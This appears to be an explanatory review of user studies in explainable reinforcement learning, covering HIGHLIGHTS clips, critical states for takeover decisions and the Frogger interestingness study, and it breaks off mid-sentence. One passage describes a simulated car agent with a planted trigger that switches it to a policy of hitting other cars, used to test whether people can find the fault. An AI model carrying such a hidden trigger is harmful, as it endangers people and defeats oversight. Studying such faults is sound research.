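# Do explanations of reinforcement-learning agents help people judge when an agent needs adjustment?

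## What people are asked to judge about a reinforcement-learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes a situation, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward, often many thousands of times, and adjusts its choices to collect more reward. Researchers have applied the method to games and robots, among other things. The people who rely on an agent may have had no part in building it, and the field of explainable reinforcement learning tries to explain to them what the agent does and why. Researchers test whether these explanations improve people's judgement by showing agents to participants, mostly in small games, and asking questions whose answers the researchers already know.

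### States, rewards and policies in a small game

FrozenLake, a common practice environment for these agents, is a grid of ice tiles with a start, a goal and several holes. The state is the tile the agent is on, and the actions are moves in four directions. The reward function, the rule that scores the agent's actions during training, gives a score of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else. Falling into a hole ends the attempt. Training produces a policy, a rule that picks an action for each state.

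Many agents arrive at a policy by way of Q-values. A Q-value is the agent's estimate of the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state. Later rewards count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. If the ice is not slippery, so that every move has a certain result, the value of action *a* in state *s*, with the best possible play afterwards, is

Q(s, a) = r + γ · max Q(s′, b)

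where *r* is the immediate reward, *s′* is the next tile, and the maximum runs over the actions *b* available there. With γ at 0.9, the step onto the goal has a value of 1, the step before it 0.9, and the step before that 0.81. A step into a hole has a value of 0. The agent starts without correct values, improves its estimates from experience, and ends up taking the highest-valued action on each tile.

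This procedure does not store the reasons for an action. A value of 0.81 could describe an open path of three moves or a three-move detour around a hole. Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, make the general point that a policy determines which action to take, but the reasons for preferring that action are lost during training. Delayed reward makes those reasons harder to recover, because the move that decided the outcome may have brought no reward when the agent made it. In larger problems, a neural network replaces the table of values, so there is no table to read.

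### Four judgements that come apart

"Understanding the agent" can mean judging at least four things: how competent the agent is overall, in which situations it fails, whether it needs adjustment, and what to adjust. An agent needs adjustment if someone should change its perception, reward function, training or policy before relying on it.

Fear-water, an agent that Sequeira and Gervasio built for the arcade game Frogger, shows how much the answers can differ. The player moves a frog across a road full of cars, then over a river by jumping on logs, to reach a lilypad. The standard reward function gave 5,000 points for reaching a lilypad and subtracted 200 for a death in the river. For Fear-water, the researchers raised the river penalty to 10,000. They also started its Q-values at 0 instead of 5,000, which made it less likely to find a lilypad while exploring. Over 2,000 test games, the agent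 never got past the first level. It lost 3,604 lives to cars, 2,396 by running out of moves and none in the river.

Fear-water detects cars exactly as well as the best agent in the study, and it can cross the road. It then stalls on the grass strip beside the river, because the move towards the water has a far lower value than any other move, and a car usually kills it after it stalls. Fixing this requires changing the reward function (and perhaps the starting values). Someone who watches the agent play will probably conclude, correctly, that it plays poorly, that cars kill it, and that it needs help. They would naturally go on to recommend better car detection or more training on the road, which are the wrong adjustments.

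Sequeira and Gervasio also built an agent whose perception was actually at fault. Their High-vision agent detected cars from too far away, played too cautiously, and lost most of its lives by reaching the move limit. It reached level 2 on average, compared with 4.6 for the best agent. Both weak agents need adjustment, but the repair for one would not help the other, and longer sight might well make Fear-water worse. In the questionnaire, participants judged how good each player was, in which regions it needed practice and whether it needed help, but not what kind of help.

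### Kinds of explanation

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) sorts techniques by the part of the agent they explain. Four kinds of technique recur in experiments with people.

A behaviour summary is a short set of video clips, chosen by some rule to represent how the agent acts across many situations. A saliency map is an image marking the parts of the input that most affect the agent's output. One way to make it is to blur a patch of the screen and measure how much the policy changes. Reward decomposition splits a Q-value into parts, one for each named type of reward, and usually shows them as bars. A counterfactual explanation shows the smallest change to the situation that would have led the agent to act differently.

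The last three are normally local explanations, which concern one decision in one state. A behaviour summary covers many states but leaves the viewer to work out the reasons. For Fear-water, well-chosen clips would show a frog stalled beside a river, but not why it stalled. Reward bars for that moment would show the cause, one enormous negative bar for drowning, but not how often it matters. The basic argument for multi-aspect explanations, which convey several kinds of information together, is that they can give the viewer both. This still has to be tested on people, because more material also takes more effort to absorb.

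### How researchers score a judgement

To score a judgement, researchers need a ground truth, a measured fact about the agent that they can check the answer against. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) compiled the main options in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. These differ a good deal in which of the four judgements they can be used to score.

In the simplest task, next-action prediction, the participant sees a state and an explanation and predicts the agent's next move. The researcher checks the answer by running the policy. Gyevnar and Towers illustrate the task with a soldier in a small grid world who can move in four directions or attack, so a random guess would be right about one time in five. The test is easy to run and suits most games. But an agent may take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach its goal, so predicting single moves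 correctly is weak evidence that a person understands the agent's overall behavior. For example, a person who has noticed that the Fear-water frog never jumps could predict many of its moves correctly without knowing what to repair.

Choosing the better of two agents comes closer to judging an agent's competence. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes one version of this task, in which researchers rank several reward functions in advance, from sensible to irrational, and participants choose between two agents trained on different ones. Participants who guess can expect to be right 50 per cent of the time. Even those who always choose correctly have only ranked the two agents, and the better one may still be unfit for use.

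Researchers can instead ask people to rate each agent and compare the ratings with measured performance. Sequeira and Gervasio did this for overall ability and for each region of the Frogger screen. The results of such a comparison depend heavily on which measurement is treated as correct. For the question of where a player "needs more practice", they used the number of deaths in each region. The Fear-water agent never learned to play the river part of the game, but it also never died there, so participants who ticked the river moved the group's answers away from the measured pattern. The number of deaths is therefore a poor measure of what the agent lacks, although it is a fair measure of where the agent dies.

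To test whether people can name an agent's fault, researchers need agents whose fault they already know, generally because they introduced it. Goal prediction, another test on Gyevnar and Towers's list, is similar. Researchers train several agents in the same game on different reward functions and ask participants to pick each agent's goal from a list, which may include goals as odd as dying quickly. A correct answer identifies the behavior that the reward function rewards, which is what needs to change if the reward function is faulty. Goal prediction would not help with a fault like High-vision's, which lies in the agent's vision rather than its goal.

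The choice of test also limits which explanations researchers can compare. An explanation that contains the agent's next move makes next-action prediction trivial. If participants must say which change to the scene would alter the agent's action, a counterfactual explanation may already contain the answer.

### What self-reports can and cannot measure

In many studies, participants rate how satisfied they are with an explanation, how well they understand the agent, or how much they trust it, and researchers do not compare these ratings with ground truth. Ratings on a five-point scale can still be checked if they are about the agent, as when participants rate the statement "This player needs help" and researchers compare their answers with the agent's record. The game offers no such check for "This explanation helped me understand," because that statement is about the participant's own state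 of mind.

Gyevnar and Towers object that self-reports show what users think of an explanation, but not whether it changed what they can do. They add that the answers may shift with the wording of the questions and the make-up of the sample. They would still collect self-reports. These are useful because people may not adopt a tool they find confusing, and because researchers can only identify participants who are confident but wrong by recording confidence alongside accuracy. But researchers cannot substitute self-reports for accuracy scores, because participants' ratings of their own understanding did not correlate with their accuracy in the experiment by Towers and colleagues.

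Papers use the word "objective" for different kinds of measure. Gyevnar and Towers use it for scored tests of human behaviour, while *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses it for measures that need no human feedback, such as the reward an agent collects. A claim of objective evaluation may therefore mean that nobody looked at the explanations.

Most of the surveyed papers on explaining reinforcement-learning agents didn't ask people to judge anything. Milani and colleagues found user studies in 12 of the 49 papers they covered in 2022, and Towers and colleagues report the count from the survey's 2024 journal version as 16 of 74. Milani and colleagues also criticised some of the existing studies for showing only that people believed the explanations were useful. For explainable AI in general, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*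 (2025) found such validation in 0.7 per cent of papers over a decade. That figure is probably far below the roughly one in five for reinforcement learning largely because the surveys had different criteria for including papers. Neither figure measures how many of the studies scored people's judgements against a fact.

### What people infer with no explanation at all

If 70 per cent of participants who see an explanation spot the faulty agent, we can't tell whether the explanation helped unless we know how many would have spotted it just by watching the game. Gyevnar and Towers therefore recommend a "No Explanation" condition in every study, to detect questions that people can answer by guessing or that they answer with a consistent bias.

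People bring many of their own assumptions to the task. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) showed participants videos of agents learning, without explaining what the agents were doing. In the first of two studies, nine people thought aloud as they watched an agent learn FrozenLake, imagining themselves as its teacher but unable to intervene. They talked mainly about the agent's goals, what it knew, how it made decisions, and how it learned. Some thought the agent was trying to reach the exit as safely as possible, although the reward function did not include safety. The mistake is understandable, because an agent rewarded only at the goal will still learn to avoid holes, which end the attempt. This looks just like caution. Changing the game so that falling into a hole had no consequences would show whether the agent was avoiding holes for safety or only to reach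 the goal.

The set-up may have encouraged some of these human-like descriptions. The figure on the ice looked like a person, and one of the interview questions asked what was going on in the agent's "brain". In the second study, Hilpert and colleagues used two robots instead. One had to clean a room without breaking vases, and the other had to push a box of medicine across a table. The 34 participants, recruited online, watched three clips of each robot, from early, middle and late training, and estimated after each clip how much of the task the robot had learned. Their answers fell into the same four themes. Participants credited the robots with memories, plans and a mental division of the room into quadrants, and only eight statements mentioned a machine-learning mechanism.

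The observers' estimates of progress were more accurate than their theories. Their ratings of learning rose from clip to clip in both tasks, as would be likely if they simply expected practice to help. But they also rated the cleaning robot as the quicker learner early on and the other robot as quicker later, and the actual reward curves crossed in the same way. This is some evidence that people can follow an agent's competence by watching it, at least in simple tasks and when told the objectives and rewards beforehand, as Hilpert and colleagues' observers were. The study did not test whether observers could find a fault, because both robots trained until they succeeded and observers were not asked whether either needed adjustment.

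A study therefore needs both working and broken agents, as well as a group without explanations. If every agent works, participants can get a perfect score by approving all of them, and an explanation that merely makes agents look good will appear to improve judgement. Participants can also get a perfect score by rejecting every agent if all of them are broken. The working agent should make visible mistakes too. Sequeira and Gervasio's best Frogger agent lost 2,395 lives in the river over its 2,000 test games, while the Fear-water agent lost none there. A viewer who considered only drownings would choose the best agent for adjustment instead of Fear-water.

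## Highlight videos chosen by one criterion

People can't watch all 2,000 of an agent's test games, so someone has to choose which moments to show. Two studies chose them by a single measure, how much the agent's choice of action matters in a given state. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) tested whether videos made this way help people pick the better of two game-playing agents. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) asked people whether they would trust an agent and when they would take control away from it.

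### How HIGHLIGHTS picks its clips

HIGHLIGHTS is an algorithm that turns recorded play into a short behaviour summary. It scores each state by its importance, the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values available there:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

A large gap means that, by the agent's own estimates, a wrong move there would cost a lot of future reward.

Suppose Pacman is in an open part of the maze with no ghosts nearby, and the Q-values of his four moves are 410, 405, 400 and 395. The importance of that state is 410 − 395 = 15. A little later, a ghost is just below him. The Q-values of moving up, left and right are now 390, 380 and 370, but that of moving down is only 60, so the importance is 390 − 60 = 330. HIGHLIGHTS would choose the second state, even though the agent expects slightly more future reward in the first.

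In the experiments, the algorithm worked through 50 simulated games for each agent and kept five clips:

1. At every step, it adds the current state to a running record of the latest 40 and computes the state's importance.
2. If the summary has fewer than five clips, the state earns a place. If the summary is full, the state must beat the least important one already in it, which then drops out.
3. The game runs on for ten more states, and the algorithm saves the latest 40 as the clip. The viewer therefore sees the run-up to the important moment and a little of what follows.
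4. No other state can earn a clip until 50 states have passed, which stops clips from overlapping.

The last step has a small drawback, since a more important moment 30 states later cannot get its own clip. Repetition is a bigger problem. If the five most important moments are all narrow escapes from a ghost in a corner, the viewer sees the same thing five times.

Amir and Amir's variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, deals with this by changing the comparison in step 2. It compares the new state with the most similar state in the summary and replaces that state only if the new one is more important. A moderately important state can then stay in the summary if no similar state is more important. The method needs a measure of how similar two states are, such as the distance between lists of their features.

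### Choosing between three Pacman agents

Amir and Amir trained three Ms. Pacman agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points, so the researchers knew which agents were better. They compared HIGHLIGHTS with two simpler summaries. One showed the first five clips of play, much like what someone would see if they watched until they ran out of time, and the other showed five random clips.

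The first experiment had 40 participants, recruited online. Each saw pairs of summaries, made by the same method for two different agents, and chose which agent should play on their behalf. There were nine pairs, and each correct choice earned ten cents. The clips did not show the score.

Amir and Amir report that the odds of picking the better agent were 2.38 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12.09 times as high as with the opening clips. A person with a 50 per cent chance of being right from random clips would therefore have about a 70 per cent chance with HIGHLIGHTS. The advantage over random clips was statistically significant only when people compared the 400-game agent with the 2,000-game agent. The two weakest agents were hard to tell apart in any video, and the weakest and strongest were easy to tell apart even from random clips.

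The opening clips were especially misleading for that last pair. Participants often described the best agent's play as risky, and one predicted that it would die first, so Amir and Amir suspect that it took more risks early in the game. Watching an agent's first minute or so may therefore be worse than watching a few random moments.

In the second experiment, another 48 participants compared HIGHLIGHTS, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and random clips. The odds of a correct choice were 3.06 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 5.15 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV outperformed HIGHLIGHTS only on the hardest pair, the 200-game and 400-game agents, with an odds ratio of 4.2. Participants often explained their choice on this pair by saying that the weaker agent got eaten in one of the clips, or that the stronger one ate ghosts. Diversity probably helped partly because it let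 the video include a failure.

Participants' confidence did not match their accuracy very well. In the second experiment, they were right more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but no more confident. On the easiest pair, they were more confident with the diverse clips than with the plain ones, but not detectably more accurate. Amir and Amir suggest that people may think a short video is enough because they don't know what it left out.

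The main result also held for a different set of agents. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2022), in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, tested 133 people on neural-network Pacman agents with different reward functions. Those who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips chose the higher-scoring agent more often than those who saw randomly sampled clips (other groups also saw saliency maps).

These experiments are good evidence that importance-based clips help people rank agents, but no participant had to decide whether a single agent was good enough to use.

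### Critical states and the decision to take over

Huang and colleagues were interested in people who supervise an agent while it works, such as a passenger in a self-driving car who may need to take the wheel. They call a state critical if acting at random there would turn out much worse than acting well:

max Q(s, a) − mean Q(s, a) > t

The researchers choose the threshold *t*. Huang and colleagues' measure resembles importance, but it compares the value of the best action with the average value of all the actions instead of with the worst. In the Pacman example, the open maze scores 7.5 and the state with the ghost scores 90. If three of the four moves led to a ghost, with values of 390, 60, 60 and 60, HIGHLIGHTS would still give the state 330, but Huang and colleagues' measure would rise to 247.5. Their measure therefore scores a state with only one good option higher than a state with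 one bad option, while HIGHLIGHTS treats the two as equally important.

Huang and colleagues give a second definition for policies that assign a probability to each action. A state is critical if the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability across the actions, is low. This definition works only if the agent acts fairly randomly when little is at stake. Ordinary training can produce a policy that always picks the same action in a given state, which would make every state critical. To avoid this, they used a training method that rewards randomness as well as success. In practice, they found the Q-value definition more reliable.

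Their argument for showing critical states is that they tell a supervisor when to intervene. It assumes that the supervisor knows the task and has their own view of which situations matter:

- If the supervisor thinks a situation doesn't matter, they can leave the agent alone.
- If it matters, and they have seen the agent act correctly in a similar critical state, they can also leave it alone.
- If it matters, but nothing like it was among the agent's critical states, they should take control.

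The last rule is demanding because the supervisor has to notice that something is missing. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their approach puts a considerable mental burden on the user.

They first tested people's reactions in Pong, a game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. Instead of using trained agents, the researchers put together five sets of critical states by hand, each with at most one error, so that they knew what participants ought to conclude. One set was correct, one lacked a critical state, two included a state that wasn't critical, and one showed the paddle making the wrong move. Each of the 72 participants saw one of these sets or, in a sixth group, was told only that the policy won 95 per cent of its games. They then rated their trust in the policy and said whether they would take control in six situations. Only two of these were critical, with the ball about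 to reach the paddle.

Participants who saw the wrong move trusted the policy less than those who saw the correct set, were less willing to deploy it, and thought it needed more help (p < 0.0001 for all three). A missing or superfluous critical state did not significantly change these ratings. People in those groups took control somewhat more often in the two critical situations, but this could easily have been chance (p = 0.11). The groups averaged only 12 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Still, participants reacted much more strongly to a visible mistake than to an absence, and the third rule depends on absences.

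Almost half of the participants who had seen the paddle act correctly in similar situations still took control in a critical one, even though they didn't need to. This is the closest that either 2018 study came to testing whether people can tell when a single agent needs adjustment, since each person judged one policy with nothing to compare it to. But the policies were hypothetical, so the ratings couldn't be checked against actual performance.

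### Two driving policies

In their main experiment, Huang and colleagues trained two policies to steer a car past slower traffic in a simple highway simulator. Policy A trained for 10,000 iterations and crashed about once every 700 time steps. Policy B trained for 3,000 iterations and crashed about once every 640. Some crashes were unavoidable because the agent could steer but not brake. The overall crash rates were close, but B failed in a few simple situations that A handled.

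To select ten critical states for each policy, the researchers recorded 10,000 time steps of driving, kept the most critical tenth, grouped those into ten clusters of similar states, and took the most critical state from each cluster. Sixty participants saw how the cars acted in these states, in random states, or over a continuous minute of driving. Everyone judged both policies and rated how likely they would be to take control in nine situations, seven of which were critical.

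When asked about particular interventions, participants who saw the critical states were significantly more inclined to take control from B than from A (p = 0.001). The other two groups showed no such difference. Ratings of general trust differed in the same direction, but the difference was not statistically significant.

This is an early direct test of when people would step in, but it doesn't show that they knew when to take over. The statistical test pooled all seven critical situations, and Huang and colleagues name only two in which B fails and A succeeds, so people could have produced the result by trusting B less everywhere. To rule that out, the researchers would have needed to score each intervention against what the policy was about to do. People who saw critical states were also less willing than the other groups to take control from either policy. Whether that was a benefit or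 over-trust depends on whether the car would have coped.

*"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (Menkes, Hallak and Amir, 2025) came closer to testing the timing. Its simulated car drove well in three of four lanes, but in the leftmost lane it switched to a crude policy that either only accelerated or only slowed down. The 160 participants watched a five-episode summary, then repeatedly chose which of two paused scenes they would take over in. In the five questions that counted, one scene was paused just before the car acted badly.

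Menkes and colleagues scored each candidate summary by how well a simple model trained on it predicted the agent's actions in situations outside the summary, rather than choosing episodes by importance. Participants who saw a high-scoring summary made better takeover choices than those who saw a low-scoring one (p = 0.02). This suggests that a summary can help people locate a weakness if it represents the agent's behaviour well. The experiment did not include HIGHLIGHTS or a group without a summary, so it doesn't show which selection rule is best or how much people would have worked out unaided. Participants also had to take over in exactly one scene of each pair, so the experiment couldn't measure the tendency to intervene too often that appeared in Pong.

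### What important moments leave out

The case for showing only important moments is strong, because viewers have limited time and most of what an agent does tells them little. Huang and colleagues give the example of a car on an empty highway, where speeding up or drifting slightly doesn't affect the outcome. Amir and Amir point out that a video of uninterrupted highway driving would not show how the car reacts when another driver cuts in. They also intended their summaries to include failures, unlike the videos that sports scouts make of promising players.

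However, the importance scores come from the agent under examination. Suppose a badly trained Pacman agent has never learned that ghosts are dangerous. With a ghost just below, its Q-values might be 390, 380, 370 and 375, giving an importance of 20 instead of 330. HIGHLIGHTS would probably leave this moment out of the video precisely because the agent handles it badly. Amir and Amir recognise this problem and suggest combining the importance scores of several agents. Faults that widen the gap between Q-values are more likely to appear in the video. Fear-water's Q-values had an enormous gap at the riverbank, so HIGHLIGHTS would probably have picked clips of the frog standing there.

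Highlights can also miss ordinary weaknesses. An agent that wastes a point or two on each of several hundred steps may lose as much as it would in one collision, but all of those steps could fall outside the five most important. *I Don't Think So* (2021) notes that two agents that act alike in important states can have similar highlights even if their overall ability differs greatly. Five clips also don't show how often each kind of moment occurs. Sequeira and Gervasio describe highlights chosen by the largest gap in Q-values as representative of the agent's best performance, and their own study found that showing only good or only bad moments can mislead viewers. "Best" is a little too strong, since one of the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summaries showed Pacman getting eaten. But an agent that follows its Q-values always takes the action it rates highest, so a mistake counts as important only if the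 agent rates some other action much lower.

Clips of an agent in familiar conditions may also show little about how it behaves in unfamiliar ones. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, note that an agent that always starts in the same room may never enter the others, so clips of its normal play cannot show what it does there. They steered the agent into a wider range of places before recording it. On one of two tests about how the agent would behave from a new starting point, these clips helped people more than critical states or random clips did.

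### Looking for a planted fault

*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) reports a small test of whether 13 graduate students could identify what was wrong with an agent, which neither 2018 study asked its participants to do. The agent was a simulated car that drove normally until it was in the second lane and directly above another car on the screen. It then switched to a policy aimed at hitting other cars. The students knew about the collisions and had to find the trigger. Five could browse 40 HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, and eight used ASQ-IT, a search tool that finds clips matching a situation the user describes.

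Both groups began by proposing triggers after watching two example videos. Four of the five students in the HIGHLIGHTS group included the right trigger among their guesses, but after browsing the clips only one gave it as a final answer. Three had rejected it in favour of a broader answer that was only partly right. In the ASQ-IT group of eight, the number with the right trigger rose from two to four.

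The study had few students and one of the researchers sat in on every session, so the difference between the groups is weak evidence that one tool is better. But the students' explanation for their trouble follows from how HIGHLIGHTS works. The clips tended to show moments just before a crash, when the choice of action matters most, and often left out the earlier moment that triggered the change. One student said that watching more of the same behaviour "wouldn't help me because I need to refute". To rule out a trigger, the students also needed to see the car driving normally in that situation, but they had no way to ask for such a clip.

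HIGHLIGHTS-DIV is still a standard comparison for newer methods and is not easy to beat on accuracy. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) compared HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips with summaries that a language model wrote from logs of the agent's play. In a study of 192 people, 75.5 per cent thought the text was better for understanding the agent's overall behaviour. But when participants had to match a summary to a video of the right agent, accuracy did not differ significantly between the two formats on any of the three questions, though those who had read the text were significantly more confident on one of them.

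## The Frogger study: building summaries from several aspects

HIGHLIGHTS ranks moments by a single number, the gap between Q-values. In their Frogger study, Sequeira and Gervasio kept its method of cutting short clips from recorded play but chose the moments by several other criteria, such as how often a situation came up or how consistently the agent acted in it. They also asked viewers whether each agent needed help. Each agent had played 2,000 test games, so the researchers could compare the viewers' answers with its results in those games.

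### Four dimensions of an agent's history

Sequeira and Gervasio call the moments they look for "interestingness elements". To find them, a program records how often the agent meets each state, how often it takes each action there and which state comes next. It combines this data with the agent's Q-values. The records covered 4,000 games for each agent, half from training and half from testing.

In this study, the agent's state consists only of what lies above, below, left and right of the frog. In each direction, that can be a car, a log, water, a lilypad, the edge of the screen or nothing. Positions that match in all four directions count as the same state, so the agent cannot tell an empty stretch of road from empty grass.

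The first dimension is frequency, which picks out the states the agent met most and least often. Common states show its typical behaviour. Rare states are harder to interpret, because they may be difficult to reach, the game may seldom produce them, or the agent may have learned to avoid them. Fear-water met 35 states no more than 150 times each, compared with 8 for the best agent, partly because Fear-water soon learned to keep off the logs.

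Execution certainty measures how consistently the agent acts in a given state. The researchers use evenness, a version of entropy scaled to run from 0 to 1:

ξ(s) = −Σ p(a) ln p(a) / ln N

Here *p(a)* is the share of visits to state *s* in which the agent took action *a*, and *N* is the number of available actions, four in Frogger. The sum skips actions the agent never took. Suppose a frog moves up on 70 per cent of its visits to a state and in each of the other directions on 10 per cent. The numerator is 0.25 + 0.69 = 0.94, and ln 4 is 1.39, so the evenness is about 0.68. It would be 0 if the frog always moved up and 1 if it moved in all four directions equally often. When they counted elements for each agent, Sequeira and Gervasio called a state certain at 0.1 or below and uncertain at 0.85 or above, so the state in this example would be neither.

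They calculated these shares from both training and testing, to capture situations that were hard for the agent to learn. But the clips came only from the test games, when the agent almost always took its highest-valued action. A clip of an "uncertain" state may therefore show a frog moving without visible hesitation.

Transition value compares a state with the states that follow it. The value of a state, V(s), is the highest Q-value available there. The definitions are:

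- *s* is a local minimum if V(s) ≤ V(s′) for every state *s′* that the agent has reached directly from *s*.
- *s* is a local maximum if V(s) ≥ V(s′) for every such state.

A state worth 800 is a local maximum if the agent has gone from it to states worth 650, 720 and 790. For the best agent, the maxima were moments when the frog sat on a log facing a lilypad. The minima included the start of each new frog's journey and the bottom corners of the screen.

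These values are the agent's own estimates, so the agent is not necessarily playing well in its highest-valued state. Fear-water would not cross the river, yet its highest-valued state had the river ahead, a car behind, the edge of the screen on the left and nothing on the right. Knowing this could help someone considerably in diagnosing the fault.

The last dimension, sequences, joins these moments. The program builds a graph of all the states and the moves the agent has made between them, then finds the most likely route from a minimum to each maximum. A route's likelihood depends on how often the agent chose each action along the way and how often that action led to the next state. The program multiplies each route's likelihood by the value of the maximum at its end and keeps the route with the highest score. For example, a route with a likelihood of 0.5 to a state worth 3,000 scores 1,500,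 which beats the 1,000 scored by a route with a likelihood of 0.2 to a state worth 5,000. The resulting clip should show the agent getting out of a bad situation and into a good one.

The researchers left some elements of the full framework out of the user study. One of them, contradictory goals, compares an agent's maxima with a list of goals that its designer supplies. It flagged all three of Fear-water's maxima and none of the other agents', because only Fear-water placed its highest values on states with no lilypad ahead. Participants therefore did not see the framework's most direct evidence of a faulty reward function.

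### The three agents

All three agents played under the same rules. Each had three lives and up to 100 moves to finish a level by getting two frogs to the lilypads. Cars and logs sped up with each new level. A game ended when the agent ran out of lives or after 300 time steps. Besides scoring lilypads and deaths, the reward function subtracted 300 for losing the last life and 1 for each step.

| Agent | Built-in fault | Mean level reached | Lives lost in the river | Lives lost to cars | Lives lost to the move limit | Total lives lost |
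|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized | None | 4.6 | 2,395 | 1,051 | 14 | 3,460 |
| High-vision | Detects cars from too far away | 2.0 | 411 | 888 | 3,027 | 4,326 |
| Fear-water | Penalty of 10,000 for dying in the river | 1.0 | 0 | 3,604 | 2,396 | 6,000 |

The figures come from the 2,000 test games. Each agent has a different main cause of death, so viewers had three patterns to recognise.

Sequeira and Gervasio tuned the Optimized agent's vision by trial and error. The agent detects cars up to 60 pixels away in its own lane and 40 pixels away in the lanes directly above and below. Each hop covers 40 pixels. The agent still falls into the river fairly often, partly because it has no information about the logs' speed. A log it detects may not be there when it lands.

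For High-vision, the researchers raised the two ranges to 140 and 120 pixels. The longer ranges made the agent worse because it detects only that a car is within range, not how far away it is. A car more than three hops away looks the same to the agent as one about to hit the frog, so it treats many safe gaps as dangerous.

Fear-water's river penalty is twice the reward for a lilypad, and it lost all three lives in every test game.

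### Eleven ways to summarise the same player

The researchers made eleven summaries of each agent. Six used a single type of element, three combined the two extremes of one dimension, one contained a clip of every type, and one showed a single sequence.

| Summary | What it shows | Clips |
|---|---|---|
| Max | Local maxima | 4 |
| Min | Local minima | 4 |
| Cert | States where the agent acted consistently | 4 |
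| Uncert | States where its actions varied most | 4 |
| Freq | The most common states | 4 |
| Infreq | The rarest states | 4 |
| Max-Min | Two maxima and two minima | 4 |
| Cert-Uncert | Two certain and two uncertain states | 4 |
| Freq-Infreq | Two common and two rare states | 4 |
| All | One clip of each of the six types | 6 |
| Seq | One sequence from a minimum to a maximum | 1 |

Each ordinary clip lasted 21 time steps, or about five seconds, with the chosen moment in the middle. The sequence could run for up to 80 steps, about as long as a four-clip summary, which had 84. The All summary had 126, so its viewers had to absorb 50% more footage than viewers of a four-clip summary, as well as more kinds of moments.

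To avoid showing near-identical clips, the program also considered how far apart the moments were in game score. When it had one clip too many, it multiplied the widest score gap between any two clips by the narrowest for each set it could keep, and chose the set with the largest product. For example, if five candidates come from moments with scores of 0, 100, 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000, the program drops the clip at 100, because the remaining four are at least 2,000 points apart and still cover the whole range. This favours clips from different stages of a game, so it probably helped least with Fear-water, which never got beyond the first stage.

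The researchers also made each clip fade in and out, because they had found that viewers sometimes couldn't tell which part of the action to notice.

The paired summaries have the same number of clips as the single-aspect ones, so the comparison between one aspect and several is reasonably fair. But none of the eleven summaries used random clips or the importance score from HIGHLIGHTS, and no group answered without a summary, so the results show only how these summaries compare with one another.

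### What participants saw and answered

Sequeira and Gervasio recruited 82 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid them $7.50 each. Participants read the rules of Frogger and took a five-question quiz about them. The researchers removed five people who answered two or fewer questions correctly or finished the survey in under six minutes, leaving 77.

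Each participant worked through six scenarios, chosen at random from the eleven. Each scenario used one type of summary for all three agents and showed the videos side by side in random order. Participants saw six because all eleven would have tired them and a single one would have wasted the effort of learning the task. Between 36 and 50 people judged each type of summary.

The videos hid the score, level, remaining moves and lives. Participants had to play all three videos before the questions appeared, and could replay them as often as they liked. The instructions asked them to judge how well each player could play in general, not just how it had done in the videos.

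They answered four questions about each player. The researchers paired each question with a measurement from the test games.

| Question | Wording | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Select the regions where each player "normally spends more time" | Share of game time spent in each region |
| Practice | "Select the regions where you think each player needs more practice" | Deaths in each region, excluding lives lost to the move limit |
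| Level | "The player is capable of reaching advanced levels" | Mean level reached |
| Help | "The player needs help to be better at the game" | Mean number of lives lost per game |

For the first two questions, participants could tick any of four regions: the river, the grass strip in the middle, the road, and the grass at the bottom. They had to tick at least one region for the question about time, but could leave the one about practice blank. For the other two questions, they rated their agreement from 1 to 5. Finally, they reported how confident they were in their answers for that scenario.

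The help question comes closest to asking whether an agent needs adjustment, but its wording is loose. Any player that sometimes loses a life could use help to get better, so people could reasonably agree with the statement about all three agents. Optimized lost about 1.7 lives per game, High-vision 2.2 and Fear-water 3.0, but these figures don't establish how many lives a player must lose before it needs help. We can use them to check whether people ranked the agents correctly or exaggerated the differences between them, but not whether people were right about which agents needed adjustment.

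The practice measurement also has a gap because it ignores lives lost to the move limit. These account for 70 per cent of High-vision's losses and were the clearest sign of its excessive caution.

Participants also didn't know that they were watching reinforcement-learning agents. The instructions called the agents "players", and the researchers wanted people to believe that they were human. To keep people from carrying over what they had learned, the instructions also said that the players were different in every scenario, although the same three agents appeared each time. Sequeira and Gervasio argue that because viewers didn't know that reinforcement learning was involved, their findings don't depend on any particular learning algorithm. That is a fair point about the algorithm, but someone who thinks a player is human has no reason to suspect a badly set penalty or a miscalibrated sensor,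 and will naturally think of practice as the remedy. A person deciding whether to rely on a real agent would know that it was a program.

The instructions didn't explain how the researchers had chosen the clips, either. A person watching the Min summary saw four bad moments without being told that the program had picked them because they were bad. The researchers later suggested adding short descriptions of what each set of clips conveys, along with figures on overall performance. The study therefore tested the clips on their own. Labels might have made a large difference for Fear-water, because its "best" moments look nothing like success.

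### IxDRL and agents with neural networks

Counting visits to each state works in this version of Frogger because no agent met more than 390 different states. An agent that takes in screen images or the angles of a robot's joints may never meet exactly the same state twice, so nearly every state would count as rare. Sequeira and Gervasio (2023), in *IxDRL*, extended their approach to deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks represent the policy and the values. Their toolkit scores each moment of play from −1 to 1 on as many as seven dimensions:

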